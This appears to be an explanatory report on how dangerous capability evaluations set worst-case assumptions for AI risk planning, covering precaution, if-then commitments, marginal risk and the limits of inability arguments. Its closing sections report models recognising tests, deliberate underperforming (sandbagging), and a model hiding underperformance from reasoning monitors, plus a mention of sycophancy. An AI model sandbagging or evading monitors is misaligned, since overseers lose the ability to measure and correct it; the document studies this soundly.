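# Using dangerous capability evaluations to set worst-case assumptions for AI

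## What is a worst-case assumption, and how could a test result set one?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. A worst-case assumption is the most severe scenario that a developer or regulator agrees to plan for. AI developers and some governments now use these evaluations to help choose that assumption. They plan for a harm if the model has the ability that the harm depends on, and may leave it out if the model does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe AI risks in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that the limit of acceptable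 risk in this field is most often a level of model capability.

In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They planned for this harm without waiting for proof that the models could contribute to it.

### Planning without a track record

Most safety planning starts from things that have already gone wrong. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and roughly what it costs, so the open question is how often a given dose causes it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use this example to show what planners for AI lack. Many of the large harms that AI might cause have neither happened nor entered anyone's imagination in useful detail. The authors borrow a simple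 model from insurance, in which total losses up to time t are the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events, and each Z is the loss from one event. To use even this simple model, someone has to estimate how large Z tends to be, which requires some idea of what the event is.

Incident records are of limited help. They often show that something happened but not which AI tools or abilities played a part, and sources disagree widely about the damage, as participants reported at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). As AI spreads into ordinary operations, it also gets harder to establish a baseline of what attackers achieve without it. New capabilities may have no incident history at all. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends making up for missing data with structured expert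 estimates and with simulations that draw uncertain quantities from a range of values. Both methods are sensible, but they need a scenario, since an expert can put a probability on one step of an attack only after someone has described the attack.

So planners have to write the scenarios themselves. American insurers already do this for terrorism, because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires them to estimate their losses from attacks that never took place. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one such exercise, which specifies a car bomb with 15,000 curies of caesium-137, the street corner in Atlanta where it explodes, and the wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues would like teams to write AI scenarios in the same way, and separate underwriters to price them.

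It is hard to decide how bad a worst-case assumption should be, because someone can always imagine a worse scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

### A safety regulator's method

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, and in 2001 it also licensed nuclear power stations. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it explained how it made decisions about hazards that nobody fully understood.

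The method begins by separating uncertainty from ignorance. Assessors face uncertainty when they know which factors matter but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or what form it would take, and ignorance when they are unaware of some of the factors. They can partly address uncertainty with statistics, by attaching confidence limits to thin data or changing an assumption to see how far the answer moves. For ignorance, HSE has only social remedies, such as involving many disciplines and communities and working openly enough that outsiders can point out what the assessors missed. This matters for AI because tests mostly address uncertainty, since someone has to think of a capability before anyone can write a test for it.

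Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventive action. HSE invokes the principle when two conditions hold. First, there must be good reason, from empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. Second, the uncertainty must be so great that assessors cannot evaluate the possible outcomes confidently enough to proceed with an ordinary risk assessment.

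"Good reason" can come from a hazard's similarity to something known to be dangerous, or from a sound theory of how the harm would happen. Guidance from Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence behind government proposals, ranks records of the actual harm highest, then evidence of a similar harm, then a strong theoretical argument. The committee does not let departments invoke precaution merely because their evidence is weak. They must show that better evidence is unlikely to arrive before it is too late to act, and they must revisit the decision when it does arrive.

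Once the conditions hold, assessors construct what HSE calls credible scenarios, which are accounts of how the hazard could cause harm that are realistic enough to act on. They use these scenarios to assume the consequences and likelihoods they cannot measure. The severity of the assumption depends on how much they do not know, and can range from a "most likely" worst case to a "worst case possible". HSE's example is a chemical that scientists suspect of causing cancer. The assessor assumes that exposure *will* cause cancer, and very strict controls apply to the chemical. The assumption may be false, but it gives employers a definite standard to meet until the evidence is clearer.

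A worst-case assumption can also be too extreme. HSE wants its scenarios to reflect what could really happen, and in the same document it discusses the objection to rules that lead to decisions on worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality". Such decisions overestimate risk, alarm the public needlessly and achieve safety at a disproportionate cost.

Two other practices of HSE's assessors carry over well to AI. First, they build safety factors into their limits for toxic substances. The size of the factor depends on the quality of the data, the severity of the effect, and whether the evidence comes from animals or laboratory glassware rather than people. An AI evaluation is a laboratory result in much the same sense. Second, they don't treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk", although HSE says the absence "may be indicative" if appropriate and thorough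 efforts have failed to find any evidence.

All of this applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, only by analogy. HSE wrote the text two decades before such models existed, to explain its own decisions, and warns in the preface that anyone who copies the method should allow for the difference in context. HSE is moving the framework onto webpages and does not intend to change its principles. But when HSE regulates AI today, it is chiefly concerned with health and safety in workplaces and the machinery and products that people use there. Others have started to apply the British tradition to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), for instance, discusses the tradition's central standard, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", as a tool for AI developers.

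The comparison is weakest in two places. A model can become more capable after release, as users find better prompts and connect it to better tools, whereas a chemical does not become more toxic after it goes on sale. HSE also makes its assumptions as a regulator with legal powers over businesses. In AI, the company that wants to sell the model usually makes them, under commitments that are still largely voluntary.

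### What the tests observe

Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government body now called the AI Security Institute, set out four kinds of evaluation that are still the main ones.

- In a question benchmark, evaluators put a fixed set of questions to a model and observe what it knows or can work out.
- In an agent task, they give the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and observe how far it gets through a chain of steps with little or no help.
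- In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker might and observe what dangerous help they can extract, including by breaking its safeguards.
- In a human uplift trial, they give some people the model and others only existing tools such as web search, and observe the difference in what the two groups achieve. That difference is the uplift.

The Institute's early work shows that one kind of result can be a poor guide to another. Its staff asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. This gain in knowledge does not show whether anyone could grow a pathogen with a model's help. METR, a research group, told an early agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched its target and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from. A benchmark on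 writing deceptive emails would have missed that failure. In a third project, experts at the security firm Trail of Bits scored models on the separate stages of a cyberattack. They did not compare the results with those of people working unaided, so the scores could suggest uplift but not measure it.

To find the worst a model could do, evaluators usually test it before adding safeguards, and use extra training and tools to draw out its full ability. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, calls this a maximal capability evaluation. Its *Issue Brief* recommends tying the test to a specific kind of attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than to one with unlimited resources. In HSE's terms, evaluators who do this choose the "most likely" worst case over the "worst case possible", and they make that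 choice before testing begins.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the common ways developers turn test scores into a judgement. One is a relative assessment, in which they compare the new model with one they have already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model they earlier judged safe enough to release, they conclude that its biological risk is acceptable too. This takes little effort, but it relies on the earlier judgement being right.

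In a bottleneck assessment, experts name something that currently stops people from causing a particular harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model makes up for it. If it does not, the obstacle should remain however many people get hold of the model. This reasoning fails if the experts picked the wrong obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum describes a model that does badly at thinking up new biological threats but still helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models with complementary strengths to get past an obstacle that neither model could overcome alone. If a model can overcome every obstacle the experts identify, developers may add precautionary safeguards. They may also run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the attack, with and without the model.

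### Anchoring and its two inferences

Anchoring means using evaluation results to decide which harms the worst-case assumption includes. (It is unrelated to the psychological bias of the same name.) HSE's assessors choose their scenarios by judgement, whereas under anchoring, planners add a scenario when a model shows the capability it requires, and leave it out until then. Adding a scenario and leaving one out depend on different inferences, and one is much more secure than the other.

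A high score helps make a harm credible. If a model has carried out a difficult intrusion in a test, the ability is no longer speculative, which goes a long way towards meeting HSE's demand for "good reason". Some argument is still needed to connect the ability to a harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, does not supply the centrifuges. Similarly, Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts a risk as plausible only if Meta can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe and a threat scenario along it that someone could simulate. A high score and such a pathway together make a scenario credible, but they do not show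 how likely or how large the harm is.

Planners can use a low score to set a harm aside, but this inference needs far more support than inferring from a success that a model can do something. One success is enough to show the capability, but even a hundred failures show only that the evaluators did not elicit it with the methods they used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do, and that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

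A success on a capability test can tell evaluators much more than a failure. In this invented example, evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain capability. Their test detects the capability in 60% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 2% of those that lack it. If the model succeeds, the probability that it has the capability rises to about 97%. If it fails, the probability falls only to about 29%. For a failure to lower the probability to 1%, the test would have to detect the capability in about 99% of the models that have it.

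In real tests, a pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure. A model without the ability can sometimes pass, for example because the answers were in its training data, but it is unlikely to complete a long practical task by luck. A capable model can fail for many reasons, including a clumsy prompt, a missing tool, a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance. Evaluators also seldom know how often their tests detect an ability that is present. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it cannot do what a harm requires (an inability argument) therefore has to defend the quality of the search as well as report its result. The conclusion can also become outdated, because an ability that nobody could draw out at launch may be within reach some months later.

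Many results fall between the two, and the outcome then depends on what the planner assumes when the evidence is inconclusive. HSE calls for strict control of a suspected carcinogen until evidence shows that it doesn't cause cancer. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 treated their models the same way. A developer who plans for a harm only after a model has demonstrated the capability could see the same test results and leave that harm out of its plans.

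## Why let test results decide which harms are credible?

Safeguards against misuse are expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, describes the work these filters require. Engineers have to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff deal with customers whose harmless requests are blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Partner companies that serve the models have to run the same filters. No developer could do all this for every harm that someone can describe. Anchoring lets developers choose by adding a safeguard when a model shows, or comes close to showing, the ability that makes it necessary.

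Anchoring worst-case assumptions to test results can also make disagreements easier to settle. Someone who fears that AI will help terrorists make a pathogen and someone who thinks the idea is science fiction can argue for years without either learning anything. If they agree in advance on an ability that would matter and a test for it, the result can show that one of them is wrong. Anchoring also limits speculation, because anyone who proposes a scenario has to name an ability that evaluators can look for. Precautions increase as models improve, so developers can release weak models with few restrictions and don't have to decide today how dangerous the models of 2030 will be.

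### If-then commitments

Developers usually put anchoring into practice through if-then commitments, under which a developer delays release or further development of a model with capability X until safeguard Y is in place. Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A model reaches what he calls the tripwire when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has no deep expertise, but probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot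 do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because volunteers would have to make a real weapon. Karnofsky suggests simpler substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play the part of a future model over a chat channel, which would show where advice helps most. The simplest option is to ask the model questions that are much easier than advising a weapon-maker. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to manage the harder job, so this test may be enough to clear a weak model. A good score proves much less, and evaluators then need the more demanding tests. Karnofsky would also leave a safety margin by starting safeguards when results suggest that the tripwire is near.

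People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain a dangerous capability can support the same commitment to add safeguards if tests detect it. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect developers to do little more than run the tests. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies, and sixteen companies had said they would write similar ones.

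Anthropic (2026) has since assessed how its policy worked. The policy led the company to build better filters, and Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. It found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either.

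Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would clearly cross. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the more advanced capabilities, because the old policy implied that development would pause if they had them. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But when a high score would trigger something as disruptive as a pause, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to hope for a low one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's experience supports the claim that anchoring gets safeguards built, but it gives much less support to the claim that anchoring settles disputes.

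### Counting only the harm a model adds

A model can have an alarming ability without adding to the danger. For example, language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that the debate should therefore focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology. The paper is about open models, which anyone can download and modify, and which some policymakers wanted to restrict.

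Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat, the existing risk, and the existing defences. They then look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies might still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had added to the risk.

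This reasoning can add harms to the list as well as remove them. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They thought fake sexual images of real people posed a considerable marginal risk, because open models let non-experts make images of a specific person and good defences seemed hard to find. They expected these judgements to change as models and defences improved.

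Developers have widely adopted the idea. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The research group GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) calls the approach generally sensible in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk.

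Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options, a world without modern AI or a world that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compares a new model with currently available tools, including open models. GovAI found that some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

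Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth over the previous model. An evaluator who always compares a model with its predecessor never finds an increase of more than 10%. An evaluator who compares the tenth model with the world before AI finds that the chance is about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that it could gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends comparing models with standard tools such as web search, and not with every other model on the market.

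For setting a worst-case assumption, comparing a model with a world before AI is better than comparing it with rival models. The comparison with rivals measures what a developer's own release would change. But if ten available models can already help with an attack, the attack is still credible even if an eleventh adds little.

### An inability argument, step by step

Developers who set a harm aside after a low score rely on an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of four ways to argue that an AI system is safe, and compares the system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant, who couldn't steal it. The other three are like saying that the robber is in jail, that the robber is honest, or that the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's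 safety.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for a safety case about cyberattacks. They wanted to spell out the argument that developers were already making, often implicitly, when they relied on test results to release a model.

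The template starts by requiring the developer to show that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk.

The developer then lists the routes to that harm. For attacks that use known techniques, each route combines a type of attacker, a method and a target. The developer must examine at least the easiest routes, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can list kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer watches for them after release and keeps an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

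Goemans and colleagues examine a route in which a technical non-expert finds and exploits flaws in the computer systems of critical national infrastructure, such as a water or energy supplier. This attacker could be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The attack would require the model to raise the analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, so the evaluation should test whether the model can do this.

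Evaluators can't safely test the model on a real water supplier, so they choose proxy tasks, harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Here they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know, ideally from an experiment, how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search.

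Evaluators then test the model, either on an agent task, with or without hints from a person, or in a human uplift trial. When the concern is the most capable attackers, evaluators keep trying to draw out more ability until further effort brings little gain.

Suppose the model stays below the apprentice threshold on both sets. The developer concludes that the model cannot do the exercises at that level, and from this that it cannot raise a non-expert to that level against real infrastructure. The developer therefore rules out this route. After ruling out the others in the same way, it concludes that the model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of cyberattack.

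Even a perfect test would leave gaps. Goemans and colleagues define uplift as moving an attacker up a level of skill, but acknowledge that AI might instead let attackers strike more often or on a larger scale. It is also doubtful that results for easy routes apply to hard ones, because an expert may get useful help from a model that a novice can't use well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that organisations may underestimate risk when their tests don't properly account for experts.

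### What the argument takes for granted

In outline, the whole argument has six premises:

1. Any serious harm would come by one of the routes on the list.
2. Each route requires a certain capability.
3. A model with that capability could do the proxy task.
4. A model that could do the proxy task would have done it in the test.
5. The model did not do it in the test.
6. Nothing that happens after release will give the model the capability.

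Only the fifth premise is a test result. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine the others in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They say safety cases often depend on the beliefs that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it has not demonstrated, and that evaluators will see precursor capabilities (weaker abilities that serve as a warning) before dangerous ones develop.

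Developers need the belief about precursors because they cannot test a model before training it, and some models could be dangerous before release, for instance if someone stole them. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, so basic programming could serve as a warning. But the dangerous ability might follow before the next round of tests, or the same change in training might produce both abilities at once.

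In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list ten assumptions that they think developers should have to publish and defend. Three concern existing models and seven concern future ones, but three of those seven repeat the assumptions about existing models, so there are seven distinct claims. Evidence could settle some of these, while others are partly or wholly matters of judgement.

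| Assumption | Models it concerns | Empirical or a judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Existing and future | Judgement: an overlooked route can prove the list incomplete, but no test can prove it complete |
| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the ability that matters | Existing and future | Mostly empirical: researchers can check whether people or models that fail the proxy also fail more realistic tasks |
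| Evaluators have drawn out the model's ability well enough | Existing and future | Both: evaluators can see whether more effort raises the score, but have to judge when to stop |
| The dangerous capability cannot develop without the precursor | Future | Empirical, though the order seen in past models may not hold for new ones |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to act in | Future | Empirical, but hard to measure until it has closed |
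| Developers are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Future | Mostly empirical: developers know much of what they changed |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Future | Empirical, but forecasters need a track record |

Before making any of these judgements, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, what to compare the model with, and how much confidence is enough. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities, which could make a large difference. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five premises other than the test result, and the premises are independent, it can be only about 77% sure that all five hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The model might still be safe if one of them failed, but the argument would no longer show it.

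Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of the assumptions about people misusing a model. Here, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, and they can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose most of those advantages if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the main assumptions for AI systems that might cause harm on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

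Clymer and colleagues recommend a wide safety margin, because small mistakes in the premises matter less if a model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task. They rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems, since an AI able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. As models improve, the margin shrinks, and developers eventually have to base their safety case on safeguards instead.

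### Would another method need less judgement?

Defenders of anchoring can accept most of this and reply that every alternative also rests on judgement. A regulator who relies on a panel of experts assumes that they have thought of the right routes to harm and correctly guessed what models can do. A developer that plans for the worst case imaginable still has to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to include. These judgements are often harder to inspect than the premises of an inability argument, which a critic can challenge one at a time. Goemans and colleagues make a similar point when they say that explicit reasoning can reveal specific points of disagreement, though they concede that some claims in their template could prove false.

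The reply works only if developers write the argument out. A developer that publishes a low score and calls its model safe hides its judgements at least as much as any panel does. The template is more transparent because it marks some claims as assumptions without evidence. One is that it identifies all the main reasons why a test might fail to draw out an ability. Goemans and colleagues also note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that regulators could hear both sides, as in a trial.

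Barnett and Thiergart also want the assumptions stated openly, but if nobody can justify one of them, they would have regulators halt development until the developer can. Goemans and colleagues, who wrote the template, disagree because they expect even an imperfect safety case to make decisions more rigorous.

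## Can a low score show that a harm is out of reach?

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. To leave a harm out of a worst-case assumption, a developer needs an upper bound on what anyone could do with the model, by any method, for as long as they have access to it.

According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks are "not within the capabilities of established evaluation methods". One of its examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o in April 2025, which missed how readily the model agreed with users, even about self-harm. More than 100 people contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, and of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes that test AI. The document was meant to record points of broad agreement, so not every contributor necessarily endorses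 every sentence.

A low score can still support a narrower conclusion about a particular kind of attacker if the evaluators are better than that attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart require. The conclusion is stronger the further ahead the evaluators are and the longer they stay ahead.

### What sixty failures show

Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 4.9%. If p were any higher, evaluators would see at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 4.9% the 95% upper bound on p.

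An attacker can also try more than once. At a success rate of 4.9%, 60 further attempts would bring at least one success with 95% probability. So 60 straight failures are compatible with near-certain success for an attacker who is only as persistent as the evaluators were. Longer runs of failures lower the bound, but slowly:

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts at that rate |
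|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To show in this way that the attacker's chance of success is at most 5%, evaluators need about 58 failed runs for every attempt the attacker could make. No evaluator will do this for a task that takes hours and costs hundreds of dollars a run.

How freely attackers can retry depends on the harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that an OpenAI model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this many tries might be feasible for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Retrying helps attackers most when a failed attempt sets them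 back little and they can tell when an attempt has worked.

The 4.9% also applies only to the conditions of the test. If the evaluators gave the model a faulty tool, it would fail all 60 times and the calculation would still give 4.9%. Those failures would be very little evidence of how often an attacker with a working tool would succeed. The larger uncertainty is therefore how much better the model would do under other conditions, and repeating the same test does not reduce it.

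### Better tools

Evaluators run an agent inside a scaffold, software that gives the model its tools, tracks its work and controls what it sees next. The choice of scaffold can change a score a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 33% on a set of software repairs with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with more.

A model can fail a problem in the best available scaffold and still solve it in another. *ReCreate* (2026) tested the same model on software problems in five scaffolds. The model solved 184 of the problems in at least one scaffold, but only 52 in all five. In the best scaffold designed by people, it solved 147. An evaluator who used only that scaffold would have wrongly attributed the other 37 failures to the model.

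The problem still seems to affect newer models. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models handle unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63% on it, and 99% with a new adapter between the model and the test, according to the organisers' statement quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. All of these tests measure harmless skills, but evaluators run hacking tests through the same kind of software.

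Refusals can also lower a score. On its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as saying that this gives a "conservative upper bound on performance". Counting refusals this way is sensible, but it corrects for only one reason a capable model might fail. It also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model that refuses more often appears more capable.

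### More computing time

A model that works on a task for longer uses more tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Most tests stop it at a fixed number. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised that limit. Models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

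A fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks, which often matter most for a worst case. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Someone who had tested only up to 10 million would have seen no model finish and might have concluded that none could.

Extra computing time raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets far larger than usual, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks that evaluators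 already run with large budgets. A budget hundreds of times larger than usual also added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

Evaluators can use these curves to judge whether they have tried hard enough. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, all ten models they compared on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores were lower bounds on what the models could do.

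A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the method used. On HealthBench, longer runs barely raised scores, yet the best of a model's repeated answers scored about 14 points higher than its first. Someone able to pick out the best answer could therefore get more from the model than the flat curve suggests. McFadyen and colleagues treat weak gains as a property of their set-up and don't rule out larger gains with different tools.

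Sometimes a model fails a test before it reaches the part that measures the relevant skill. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could not complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to get through first. AISI added that this does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

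### When the test is too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows the limits of their ability. An inability argument relies on failures, which a saturated test no longer provides. The longest task in AISI's set of hacking exercises takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with the small token budget, so AISI could not determine how quickly they would become unreliable on longer ones. As a result, the upper ends of its estimates for these models are very wide. METR similarly could not put an upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5.

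Saturation can also make it unclear what crossing a threshold means. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that does not refuse requests could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but it noted that the test appeared saturated and used simulated conditions. A saturated test could give much the same score to a model barely at the threshold and one far above it.

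Evaluators can write harder tests, but if every model scores zero on them, nobody can tell which models are close to succeeding. A test is most informative when models pass some of it and fail the rest, so evaluators have to keep replacing their tests as models improve.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Models are now fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

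Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. The evidence on whether this recognition changes their behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it behaved covertly more often, and when they added reasoning about being in a test, it did so less often. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that the reasoning affected the model's behaviour.

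Results from *SayDo* (2026), which tests models controlling simulated robots, are less clear. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. The researchers nevertheless found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scene was probably a test and that refusing might be the right answer. It then guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

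These experiments concern how a model behaves. For a worst-case assumption, it is more troubling that a model might hide what it *can* do by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors would notice it. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed part of their ability, and a second team tried to work out which ones. The second team classified one model correctly at first, and two when it could also train the models.

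Brief further training on the test task restored the full ability of every model that was hiding it. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect which models were hiding their ability. But an evaluator looking for the worst case only needs to know what a model can do, not why its score was low. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and they warn that a model that did so for reasons of its own might be harder to deal with.

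OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related ability in a commercial model. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade oversight, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without alerting the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the result gives little reason to think that it underperforms deliberately when unprompted. But evaluators can no longer infer from sincere-looking written reasoning that a model tried its best.

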